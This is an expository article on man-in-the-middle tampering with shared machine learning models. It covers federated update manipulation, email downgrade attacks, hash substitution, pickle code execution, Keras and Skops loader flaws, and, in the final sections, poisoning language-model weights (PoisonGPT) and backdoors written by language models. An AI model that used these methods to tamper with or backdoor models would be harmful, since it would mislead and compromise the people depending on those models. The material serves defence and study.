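# Man-in-the-middle tampering with shared machine learning models

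## How models are passed on and where an attacker can sit

Man-in-the-middle tampering with machine learning models is interference with a model on its way from the people who trained it to the people who will use it. An attacker can change the model, replace it with another or stop it from arriving. The term comes from network security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a handbook for people who write internet standards, uses it for an attacker who poses as the sender to the receiver and as the receiver to the sender. Writers on machine learning use it more loosely, for anyone on the route who can interfere with what is sent.

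People share trained models because training one costs far more than copying it. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern, in which an organisation trains a general-purpose model and uploads it to a model hub, and other people download it and adapt it to their own tasks. A model hub is a website, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, that stores and distributes models. Within a company, people often use a shared folder or email instead. Models are also shared before training is finished. In federated learning, participants keep their data to themselves and exchange only model parameters in every round of training, usually through a central server.

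### What a model file contains

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it has learned. Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, writes one layer of a simple neural network as

a_(i+1) = θ(w_i · a_i + b_i)

Each layer multiplies the incoming values a_i by the weights w_i, adds the biases b_i, applies a fixed non-linear function θ and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts w and b until the last layer gives the desired answers, and people usually call both weights. Anyone who changes these numbers changes the model's outputs, and a person looking through millions of them cannot see that a few are wrong.

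To use a model, the receiver needs its weights, its architecture (which layers, in which order) and, for a language model, the tokenizer that cuts text into numbered pieces and the template that puts a user's message into the format the model expects. Some models also come with program code. transparency.dev's *ML Model Signing* (2024) describes a model as a directory of disparate files that often runs to several hundred gigabytes. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), people frequently modify or add templates and metadata after the publisher has signed the rest. An attacker can put harmful content into any of these parts, and files in some formats can run code as soon as the receiver opens them.

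### From one team to another

When one team shares a trained model with another, the first team's training program writes the weights to disk, and someone adds the tokenizer, configuration and other files. That person then emails the folder, copies it to shared storage or uploads it to a hub. The files cross the office network, one or more routers and perhaps a company proxy before reaching a server, where they may stay for an hour or for years. When the second team retrieves them, they cross another set of networks to that team's machine. A program there deserializes the model, turning the stored bytes back into a working object in memory, and then runs it.

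No step in this sequence lets the first team check what the second team received. In larger installations, nobody on the receiving side looks at the file either, because software fetches the model whenever a new server starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that some producers now sign their models (the chip maker Nvidia signs those in its catalogue), but that enforcing signature checks during download is still manual work.

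### A round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google runs it on Android phones. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network report to the server. The server selects a few hundred out of perhaps tens of thousands and sends each one a plan, which contains the instructions for the computation, and a checkpoint, which contains the current parameters of the global model. Each phone trains this model on its own data and returns an update of a few kilobytes to tens of megabytes. The server ignores updates that arrive after a set time, and abandons the round if too few arrive before then.

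The server then averages. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, write this step as

f_t = f_(t-1) + η · (1/m) · ΣU_i

Here f_(t-1) is the global model at the start of the round, U_i is the change that participant i computed, m is the number of participants in the round, and η is a step size that the server sets. In McMahan's version, the server averages whole local models and gives more weight to participants with more data. The two versions give the same result when participants have equal amounts of data and η = 1, because the average of the local models f_(t-1) + U_i is f_(t-1) plus the average of the U_i. The server then sends out f_t, and the next round begins.

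If one weight in the global model is 0.50 and four participants return changes of +0.02, +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03, the average change is 0.02 and the new value is 0.52. If an interceptor replaces the −0.01 with +3.99, the average rises to 1.02 and the new value is 1.52. In general, adding δ to one update moves the global model by η · δ/m. A large round therefore dilutes the change, but an attacker can compensate by increasing δ, and every participant in the next round receives the result.

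The server needs only the sum of the updates for this. Individual updates can reveal a good deal about the data behind them, as the US standards agency NIST warns, so a protocol called secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum without seeing them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a basic form in which each pair of participants agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two updates are 5 and 3 and the mask is 40, the server receives 45 and −37 and computes 8. (The real protocol calculates modulo a large number, so that a masked value looks entirely random, and it can still recover the sum when up to a third of the participants drop out.) The masks hide the updates but do not prevent tampering. An interceptor who changes the 45 to 47 changes the sum to 10 without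 knowing either update.

### Positions along the route

| Position | What an attacker there can reach | State of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Local network | Traffic of the devices on it | Moving |
| Router or proxy | Traffic of every machine behind it | Moving |
| Mail server | Attachments, in queues and in mailboxes | Moving and stored |
| Shared storage | Copies that colleagues have yet to fetch | Stored |
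| Model hub | Every later download of a model | Stored |
| Aggregation server | The global model, and the updates or their sum | Moving and stored |

The local network is the easiest place for an attacker to sit. On Wi-Fi, an attacker within range can receive the signal. On most office networks, an attacker can use ARP spoofing, sending forged messages that pair the victim's IP address with the attacker's hardware address, so that neighbouring machines send the victim's traffic to the attacker. Rescorla and Korver called this trivial in 2003 and noted that tools for it were readily available. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) still lists unsecured Wi-Fi and inadequate encryption as the common vulnerabilities.

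Routers are harder to break into, but Severi and colleagues point out that one router may carry the traffic of many participants. An attacker can also draw traffic to their own machine by announcing false routes between internet providers (BGP hijacking). Some company proxies decrypt traffic to inspect it and encrypt it again before passing it on, so whoever controls the proxy can read and change the traffic while it is decrypted. In a federated round, these positions matter in both directions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, count the network as an attack surface when the server broadcasts the model and again when participants train and send back their updates.

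A model file sent through a mail server, shared folder or hub stays there until someone collects it, which gives an attacker time to tamper with it. The attacker could break into the hub, but posing as a publisher may be simpler. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A token works like a password for programs, and a thief can use it to upload models under the owner's name. Some owners have access to hundreds of models.

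An interceptor in any of these positions may be able to read, alter, replace, replay or drop what is sent. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a design for federated monitoring of car drivers, treats an attacker who only stores traffic as passive and one who swaps updates before forwarding them as active. Reading leaves no trace in the model, but it can expose training data or a confidential model. Altering means changing part of what is sent, such as a few weights or one line of a template, while replacing means substituting a whole file or update. In a replay, the attacker resends something genuine, such as last year's model with a known flaw or an update from an earlier round. Encryption alone does not prevent replay, because the attacker can resend a recording without being able to read it.

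Dropping updates requires even less of an attacker. Nita-Rotaru (2023), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, a talk based partly on the work with Severi, notes that cryptography can prevent modification and injection, but it cannot force a router to deliver a packet. Encrypted traffic can still show who takes part in a round, which is enough for an attacker to choose whose updates to block.

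### Transit, storage and genuine participants

Tampering in transit changes the model's bytes while they move. The sender's copy stays intact, so the two sides would find the difference if they compared copies. Protecting the connection is the direct remedy.

An attacker who tampers with a model in storage changes the copy on the mail server, in the shared folder or on the hub. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because the file has already been altered when the receiver downloads it. The receiver needs a way to compare the file with what the sender originally released.

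A malicious participant, such as the publisher of a model or a member of a federated round, can send bad material under a genuine identity and pass every check of origin and integrity without tampering with anything in transit. A thief with a stolen token looks like the genuine publisher to the hub. Google's system requires each phone to prove that it is a genuine device running the genuine app, and Bonawitz and colleagues expected this to give some protection against compromised phones. They left open the case of people who use large numbers of uncompromised phones to steer the model.

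The aggregation server also belongs in this group when its operator is dishonest. It is the legitimate endpoint of every participant's connection, and it controls what the global model contains. *No More Guessing* (2026) studies a server that alters the model to extract training data from the updates. The paper assumes that participants apply the parameters they receive without verifying them.

### What hashes, keys, signatures and certificates prove

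A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. Anyone who has the correct hash from a source they trust can use it to check that their copy of a model is identical to the original. The hash does not identify who made the file, so if an interceptor can replace both the model and the hash printed next to it, the altered model will pass the check.

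A message authentication code adds a secret key that the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short value from the file and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation. If the values match, the receiver knows that someone with the key produced exactly this file. Outsiders can't tell whether that was the sender, because the receiver has the same key and could have computed the value too. Rescorla and Korver observe that each pair of correspondents needs its own key. A hundred colleagues who all exchange models with one another would need 4,950 keys.

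A digital signature doesn't require a shared secret. The signer uses a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves, even to third parties, that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes. It doesn't show that the model is good, and a thief who copies the private key can also produce valid signatures.

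The receiver still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement, from an organisation the receiver already trusts, that a key belongs to a named person, machine or company. Without certificates, phones taking part in secure aggregation cannot authenticate each other, so the server that passes their public keys around could hand out its own instead. Bonawitz and colleagues conceded in 2016 that this allows the server a man-in-the-middle attack, which they called essentially inevitable for users with no means of authentication. Gilbert adds that a dishonest server could invent participants. Even with certificates, if an issuer is careless or an attacker breaks in, as happened at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar in 2011, someone can obtain a certificate for a website they do not own and impersonate it.

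TLS, the protocol behind https addresses, combines these tools to protect a connection between two machines. It is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery (Rescorla, 2026, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*). The server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the private key, the two machines agree on fresh secret keys, and they encrypt and authenticate everything that follows. This proves to the client that it is talking to the named server and that nobody has changed the data on the way. The server does not verify the client's identity unless the client also presents a certificate, an arrangement called mutual TLS. One-sided TLS keeps an interceptor out of an honest participant's connection, but it does not stop a stranger from connecting and posing as a participant.

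TLS protects data only while it travels over the connection. Rescorla and Korver give the example of email. A message sent over TLS is safe between two machines but unprotected in the mailbox and on every relay along the way, whereas a signed message stays protected until the recipient examines it. The same applies to a model in shared storage. One team uploads it over one TLS connection and another team downloads it over a second, and someone can edit the file in between even if both connections work correctly. A signature made before the upload would expose the edit. It can be stored next to the model on the same server, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes, because an attacker who changes the file cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. The attacker can still replace the model with an older version and its original signature, which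 remains valid, and the receiver will notice only if they know which version to expect.

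## Sending a model by email, chat or shared folder

An emailed model passes through at least two mail servers, each of which temporarily holds a complete copy. *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email* (Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung, 2025) describes the route. The sender's mail program or webmail page uploads the message to the sender's mail server. That server checks DNS, the internet's directory of names, for the MX record that names the server accepting mail for the recipient's domain. It then transfers the message to that server using SMTP, the standard protocol for carrying mail, and the receiving server puts the message in the recipient's mailbox.

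An email attachment travels inside the message, encoded as text, so anyone who can edit the message can swap the model. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) lists man-in-the-middle interception, along with phishing and supply chain compromise, among the usual ways to get a harmful model file onto a victim's machine. Mail providers' virus scanners are a weak safeguard. The security company Protect AI emailed a model file containing an obvious backdoor program, and the file passed Gmail's attachment scan.

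### Encryption between mail servers

SMTP originally sent everything unencrypted. An extension called STARTTLS lets two servers switch to TLS after they connect. The receiving server lists the features it supports, and if STARTTLS is among them, the sending server requests it and the two set up encryption before any mail is sent. Otherwise, the sending server transmits the message unencrypted. Engineers call this approach opportunistic encryption.

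The receiving server's list of features travels unencrypted, so an attacker on the route can delete STARTTLS from it. The sending server then assumes that the receiving server doesn't support encryption and sends the message unencrypted. *SoK: Securing Email* (2018), a review of email security, calls this attack trivial. The attacker can read the message, replace the attached classifier and forward the altered message.

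An attacker can also alter mail without removing STARTTLS, because most sending servers accept a false certificate. According to APNIC's *SMTP downgrade attacks and MTA-STS* (2024), a server that receives a certificate it doesn't trust can encrypt anyway, send in the clear or refuse to send. Most encrypt anyway, which gets the mail delivered and protects it from someone who only listens. But an attacker can present a home-made certificate, decrypt the message, change it and encrypt it again for the real server.

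Stricter certificate checks would not be enough on their own. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that an attacker can forge the MX record in the DNS reply to direct mail to their own server, which has a valid certificate for its own name.

Vice's *Email Encryption Is Broken* reports on a 2015 study that found networks serving airports and airlines that suppressed STARTTLS. In seven countries, more than 20% of mail travelled in cleartext. The researchers said some of this came from legitimate filtering, such as a company checking mail for malicious content. The study measured lost encryption and doesn't show that anyone altered attachments.

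The connection between a user's mail program and the mail server can also rely on STARTTLS. FOSDEM's *Security of STARTTLS in the E-Mail Context* reports that tests of 28 mail programs and 23 servers found more than 40 problems.

### MTA-STS and DANE

MTA-STS lets the owner of a domain announce that senders must use TLS with a valid certificate. A sending server that supports it works through these steps:

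1. It looks in DNS for a record signalling that the recipient's domain has a policy.
2. It downloads the policy from a web server over https. The policy lists the permitted mail servers and says how long to remember it.
3. It checks that the server named in the MX record is on the list.
4. It connects, switches to TLS and checks the certificate against that server's name.

If the policy is in "enforce" mode and a check on the mail server fails, the sending server must not deliver the message. In "testing" mode it may deliver anyway. An enforced policy therefore stops attacks that delete the STARTTLS offer, present a false certificate or forge an MX record, if the sending server already has the policy.

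An attacker who is present at first contact can prevent the sender from getting the policy. The digital rights group EFF explains that most DNS replies carry no authentication, so the attacker can forge one that hides the policy's existence. The APNIC tests exposed a second gap, using two mail servers with enforced policies. One had a valid certificate and the other had TLS switched off, which looks the same as an attack to a sender. Gmail delivered its first message to both because it was still fetching the policy in the background, as the standard allows. It then refused to send later messages to the unencrypted server. Outlook.com and Proton Mail also passed the test, while Yahoo, Fastmail and three services that send automated mail delivered to the unencrypted server.

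With DANE, a domain's owner publishes the mail server's key details in DNS and protects them with DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures on DNS records. A sender that checks these signatures can detect a forged DNS reply even if it has never written to that domain before. DANE's reach is limited because only about 4 or 5% of domains use DNSSEC. Microsoft planned to give new customer domains DNSSEC-protected mail records automatically, but postponed the change to the second half of 2026.

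### How much mail these measures protect

Most email is now encrypted in transit. When Google began publishing figures in 2014, The Next Web reported that 65% of messages from Gmail to other providers were encrypted, as were 50% of incoming messages. By early 2025, according to Google's *Email encryption in transit*, those shares had risen to 97% of outgoing messages and practically 100% of incoming ones. The share is lower for messages forwarded through the network company Cloudflare. According to TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), about 77% of them were encrypted in the third quarter of 2026, down from 93% in an earlier quarter.

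These figures count a connection as encrypted even if nobody checked who was at the other end. Ashiq and colleagues studied whether this check happens, using test messages that people sent from 2,394 domains between February 2023 and November 2024.

| What the sending domain does | Share of domains |
|---|---|
| Encrypts when the receiver offers TLS | 94.6% |
| Accepts any certificate by default | 93.2% |
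| Always requires a valid certificate | 1.3% |
| Checks MTA-STS if the receiver has a policy | 19.6% |
| Checks DANE if the receiver has a record | 29.8% |

The participants had chosen to test their own mail, so the average domain is probably less careful. Receivers lag further behind. In January 2026, URIports' *MTA-STS adoption* counted policies at 7,377 of the top million domains. About 54% of those, or roughly 4,000 domains (0.4% of the million), were in enforce mode, where a failed check stops the mail. Ashiq and colleagues also found faults in 29.6% of the MTA-STS set-ups they scanned. DANE covers more domains, about 3.95 million in a survey cited by DMARCguard's *What Is DANE*, but they are concentrated in the Netherlands, Sweden and the Czech Republic, and at a few hosting companies.

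Even when a large provider handles a domain's mail, the domain's owner still has to publish an MTA-STS policy. In July 2026, Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found that Google and Microsoft receive the mail of 38.6% of popular domains that accept mail. Two organisations that regularly exchange models can agree on a stricter check. Microsoft's *MTA-STS and SMTP DANE mode on connectors* describes a mandatory setting, due to reach all customers by March 2026, that holds mail back unless the destination passes a full DANE check.

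### What a DKIM signature covers

DKIM adds a digital signature to the message. The sender's mail system hashes the body, including any attachments, and signs that hash together with selected headers, such as the sender's address and the subject. The receiving server fetches the public key from the sending domain's DNS records and checks the signature. If someone swaps the attached classifier after the message leaves the sender's mail system, the check fails, even if the connection was unencrypted.

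An attacker can delete the signature, which makes the message look as if it came from a system that doesn't sign. The receiver's response then depends largely on the domain's DMARC record, which states what the domain's owner wants done with mail that fails authentication. Berezin found that only 46.9% of the domains with such a record have a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing mail. Most of the others have a policy of taking no action.

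A DKIM signature is also weak evidence of who wrote the message. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, define it as a way for a domain's owner to claim "some responsibility" for a message, and they separate the signer's identity from that of the supposed author. A company's server puts the same company signature on mail from every employee's account, including one that an attacker has logged in to with a stolen password. An attacker with access to the recipient's mailbox can also change the stored message after the recipient's server has checked the signature.

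*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a November 2026 draft of a successor to DKIM, proposes that every domain that handles a message should sign it and record any changes. This would make it easier to find where an attachment changed, but the signer would still be a domain.

### S/MIME and OpenPGP

With S/MIME and OpenPGP, the author signs the message on their own device and the recipient's program checks the signature after delivery, so no mail server in between can alter the attachment unnoticed. Both standards can also encrypt the message, but encryption alone doesn't identify the author, because anyone with the recipient's public key can encrypt a message to them.

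S/MIME and OpenPGP differ in how the recipient learns whose key it is. In S/MIME, a certificate authority vouches for the key, and the sender's program attaches the certificate to the message, so the recipient can check a signature from someone they have never met. *OIDC²* (2023), which proposes a simpler way to certify identities, explains that an OpenPGP recipient has to get the fingerprint of the sender's key (a hash of it) by some other route. That takes effort, but the recipient no longer depends on a certificate authority.

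An attacker who controls a victim's mailbox may be able to obtain a new, valid S/MIME certificate in the victim's name, because some issuers verify only that the applicant can receive mail at the address. The recipient would notice only if they compared the new key with the one they had seen before.

Mail programs can also mislead people about what a message contains. *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (2019) describes covert content attacks on OpenPGP and S/MIME, in which a message includes material that the user does not see. A team can avoid relying on the mail program's display by signing the model file itself and checking the signature with a separate tool.

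Few people use either standard. *OIDC²* reports that 2.8% of email is signed, and attributes this to complex key management. In *Secure Email* (2021), a usability study, 64% of participants had never heard of S/MIME and only 18% used it. The obstacle they named most often was that their recipients didn't use it (61%), and 28% objected to paying for a certificate. *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013) found that importing a certificate into a mail program took eight or nine steps. It argued that signed email has no real value unless users have good reason to fear tampering and have confirmed the certificates, ideally face to face. Colleagues who exchange models can meet both conditions.

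### Large models, shared folders and chat

Mail providers limit attachments, commonly to a few tens of megabytes, and email encodes them as text, which makes them about a third larger. A 5 MB classifier, with about 1.25 million weights at four bytes each, becomes 6.7 MB and fits easily. HiddenLayer's *Weaponizing Machine Learning Models with Ransomware* lists the weights of ResNet18, a small image model, at about 44 MB and those of ResNet101 at nearly 170 MB. A language model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, so people send models of that size as links.

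The file behind a link can change after the email is sent. Anyone who can write to the folder can alter the model, including its owner, everyone with edit rights, the storage provider's administrators and anyone who has stolen one of their passwords. If the owner lets anyone with the link edit, so can everyone who is forwarded the email. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* also starts its threat model with an adversary who can overwrite the stored file. Mistakes with permissions are common. In research that the Internet Society published on developers' forum posts about cloud services, authentication and access control were the most frequent configuration problem. An attacker who can edit the email can also point the link at a different folder.

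In most workplace chat systems, the provider stores the file, so the provider's administrators and anyone who takes over the sender's account can replace it. End-to-end encrypted chat prevents the provider's servers from replacing the file, as long as each user has the other's real key. However, the provider usually distributes those keys and could substitute its own. Users can compare key fingerprints in person to detect this, and some services keep public logs of keys so that outsiders can spot a substitution, which is called key transparency. Cloudflare announced a public page covering key transparency in *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026).

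### A classifier and its hash in the same email

Suppose a colleague emails a 5 MB classifier and includes its SHA-256 hash in the same message. An attacker who has the password to the recipient's mailbox downloads the attachment, alters some weights and computes the hash of the altered file. The attacker then replaces the original message with a copy containing the new file and hash. When the recipient saves the attachment and computes its hash, it matches the one in the message.

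An attacker who controls the recipient's mailbox can alter a message after it arrives, even if every protection between the servers worked correctly. The altered message would fail a new DKIM check, but mail programs normally display the result that the server recorded on arrival, and the attacker can copy that record along with the other headers. An attacker who controls the sender's mailbox can send a "corrected version" with a genuine DKIM signature.

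Now suppose that the recipient phones the colleague, who computes the hash from the original file on their own computer and reads it out. It differs from the hash of the file in the mailbox, and the recipient discards the file. To succeed, the attacker would have to control the phone call as well. Several details decide whether this works:

- The recipient should make the call, using a number they already had. The attacker could have changed the number in the email, and an incoming call could come from the attacker.
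- The colleague should not read the value from a copy of the email, which the attacker may also have changed.
- They should compare all 64 characters. If they compare only the first eight, the attacker needs about four billion attempts to find an altered model that matches. By varying unimportant digits near the end of the file, the attacker can make each attempt very cheap, and an ordinary computer could finish within an hour.
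- A chat message is a poor substitute for the call if the same password opens both chat and email.

A signature avoids the need to repeat the call for every new model. Suppose the colleague gave the recipient a public key in person months ago and now signs the classifier with the matching private key, which is not stored in the mailbox. The attacker can still alter the file, but then neither the original signature nor one made with the attacker's own key will verify against the public key the recipient holds. The attacker's best remaining option may be to send an email saying that the colleague has a new key. The recipient should confirm any such change by phone or in person, as they would a hash.

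The phone call's one advantage is that it exposes the replay of an older signed version, because the hash the colleague reads out belongs to the new file. If the colleague also signs a note with the version number, date and hash, a recipient who knows which version to expect gets the same protection without a call.

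## What can be changed inside a model file

In the mailbox example, the attacker changed a classifier's answers by altering its weights. The same access would let an attacker add code that runs when the recipient opens the file, which puts the recipient's whole computer at risk. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and edit other parts, such as the tokenizer, the configuration or the chat template.

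### Code that runs on loading

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, such as finding a class by name, creating an object of that class and filling in its values. The instructions can name any function that Python can import on the receiving machine, including functions that run system commands, and Python calls it with whatever arguments the file supplies. No patch can remove this ability without breaking the format, because pickle rebuilds objects by calling named functions.

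*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows an original model file next to an altered one. The altered file starts with a few extra instructions that run the attacker's command, followed by the instructions that rebuild the model. The recipient's machine therefore runs the command and then loads the model.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, saves files as ZIP archives. Each archive holds the weights as raw numbers in separate entries, along with a small pickle entry that describes how to put them together. An attacker needs to change only the pickle entry. This leaves the weights identical, so testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the change.

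Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded files in a "weights-only" mode by default. This mode uses a restricted pickle reader that accepts only the functions and classes needed to rebuild tensors (tables of numbers) and a few basic types, and cannot import anything else. If a file needs anything else, loading stops with an error. According to the error message, loading will probably succeed with the restriction off, but this can run arbitrary code. A recipient can therefore undo the protection by changing one setting. PyTorch recommends turning the restriction off for old files that contain a whole model object and not just its weights.

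PyTorch's developers also warn that, even in weights-only mode, a malicious file may crash the program or corrupt its memory. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind. The loader did not properly check that certain instructions applied to the right type of object, or that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the archive. An attacker could therefore craft a file that corrupted memory and potentially ran code. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, but earlier versions remain vulnerable.

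### What safetensors restricts

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove executable instructions from model files. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which is structured text listing each tensor's name and number type. The rest of the file consists of the tensors' numbers, which the loader copies into memory without executing any instructions from the file. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the header may not exceed 100 MB, which prevents a malformed file from exhausting the machine's memory.

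Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned an outside audit of the safetensors format. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity. The most notable was that the auditors could append arbitrary data to a safetensors file and it remained valid. An attacker could have used this to build a polyglot, a file valid in two formats, which one program reads as harmless weights and another reads as something else. According to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the developers fixed this problem, and the auditors found no critical flaw leading to code execution.

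Safetensors is the strongest of these protections against code in the weights file because it leaves things out, including the model's architecture, which the recipient has to get from somewhere else. Common architectures come with a library the recipient has already installed, but for unusual ones, the model's publisher often supplies Python files alongside the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting, the library downloads these files and runs them with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. An attacker who can't put code into the weights file can then put it into these Python files instead.

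The older formats remain in use. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts a PyTorch model to safetensors and sends the result to the model's owner for approval. Casey and colleagues collected more than 43,000 of these proposed conversions and found that most developers ignored them.

### Six flaws in formats presented as secure

Some formats are designed to keep pickle's convenience of storing the whole model in one file while blocking harmful code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined two of them. Keras, a deep learning library, stores the model's structure as JSON, a plain-text data format, and has a "safe mode" that is on by default. Skops, a library for sharing models made with the scikit-learn toolkit, also uses JSON, and asks the user to approve any unfamiliar types before loading. The researchers assumed an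 attacker who either uploads a harmful model to a hub or sends it directly, by email or through cloud storage.

They found six previously unknown flaws, and each one let a model file run arbitrary code on loading.

| Software | How the attack worked | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The configuration named an ordinary Python function where Keras expected a layer | 3.9 |
| Keras | A layer called one of Keras's own internal functions, which turned safe mode off | Later than 3.9 |
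| Keras | The model came in an older format, for which Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | The user approved a harmless type, but an unchecked field led to dangerous functions | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | Skops checked a module name that it then ignored when choosing which function to call | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | A tool for documenting models opened pickle-based files without warning | 0.13.0 |

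JSON cannot contain running code, but both libraries use it to describe code, which the loader turns back into working Python objects. The format is therefore only as safe as the checks during this step, and those are hard to get right. After the first flaw in the table, Keras limited imports to a list of trusted modules, most of them its own. The researchers then found the second flaw, a harmful use for functions inside those modules. When they reported the third, Google's security team replied that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but the Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw.

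Updates reach users slowly. Digregorio and colleagues found that after Keras 3.9 came out, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones. A sender can't tell which version the recipient has, and an attacker only needs some recipients to have an old one.

Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded their six example files to Hugging Face, with permission, to test whether its scanners would catch the attacks. Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe result. It marked three files as unsafe, gave no final verdict on one and labelled two of the Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported that format. One scanner, which looks for pickle files, relied on the file's extension, so it missed a harmful pickle that the researchers had named as a Skops file. The scanners also flagged harmless Keras models that contained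 a custom layer.

To find out how much users trust these protections, the researchers surveyed 62 people, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. They showed these 53 people short programs and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would feel running each one.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 83% |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 15% |
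| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 53% |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 25% |

Respondents trusted Keras's safe mode more than PyTorch's weights-only mode, although weights-only mode allows far less. Safe mode's name may partly explain this. The weights-only program also required respondents to supply the model's code separately, which they may have seen as another risk. The sample is small and the researchers call the results indicative, but the increase in comfort with safe mode on is too large to attribute to chance. Almost three quarters of respondents (39 of 53) also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

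Another approach is to watch what the computer does while it uses the model, rather than inspect the file's contents. Loading a model normally involves reading files and reserving memory, and rarely requires starting another program or contacting an unknown server. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that records a model's requests to the operating system and compares them with what is normal for loading, running or training. In tests on 77,974 real models from Hugging Face and 31 example attacks, the tool raised no false alarms and missed no attacks. This result covers only attacks on the computer that runs the model, because a model altered just to give wrong answers makes the same requests to the operating system as an unaltered one.

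### When a federated server shares the first model

The first model a federated server sends out includes the architecture as well as the initial weights. Di Gennaro, Zanero and Carminati (2026), in *A Study on the Security Risks of Model Sharing in Federated Learning*, argue that sharing it exposes participants to the same loading attacks. They found that older formats without built-in protection remain widespread in federated systems. They add that model hubs increase the danger by making it easy to distribute a harmful file widely.

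In a federated system, one altered file can reach many organisations at once. If an interceptor replaces the initial model on its way to ten hospitals, and the hospitals' software loads it with unrestricted pickle, the attacker's code runs at all ten. Hospitals choose federated learning so that patient records never leave the building, but code running on the training machine can read the records there and send them out. The server faces the same risk if it uses pickle to read the updates that participants return. NVIDIA's federated learning framework, FLARE, avoids pickle and exchanges data in its own format, which is based on the compact MessagePack format.

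### Altered weights

None of these protections apply to the weights themselves, because a file with altered weights is still a valid model file. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that safetensors prevents deserialization attacks but does not address malicious model behaviour.

In the best-known demonstration, *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters made by EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing single facts in a trained model. They only had to specify the subject ("first man who landed on the moon") and the new answer.

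The name refers to the kind of change the method makes to one of the model's weight matrices. In simplified form, it replaces the matrix W with

W′ = W + u · kᵀ

Here k is the pattern of values that the layer receives when the text mentions the chosen subject, and u is the change needed in the layer's output to produce the new answer. For any input x, the edited layer then gives

W′x = Wx + u · (kᵀx)

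The number kᵀx measures how closely x matches k. If k has length 1, a perfect match gives 1, and the layer's output shifts by u. An unrelated question might give 0.01, which shifts the output by a hundredth of u, usually too little to affect the answer. An edit can therefore change many weights and still leave most of the model's behaviour almost untouched.

Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1%. Someone who screens models with ToxiGen would therefore have let this one through. The result is weaker evidence that the edit left the model's other knowledge intact, since ToxiGen doesn't test facts about space travel or history. Huynh and Hardouin worked for Mithril Security, which had a commercial interest in showing the danger because it was about to launch a product for proving where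 models come from.

PoisonGPT gives its false answer to anyone who asks about the Moon landing. A backdoor is harder to find, because it makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Attackers have usually created backdoors by training a model on doctored examples. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested whether a language model could write one directly into another model's weights. The language model had the weights and a plain-English description of the desired behaviour, but it had no training data and could not run the target model to test the edit.

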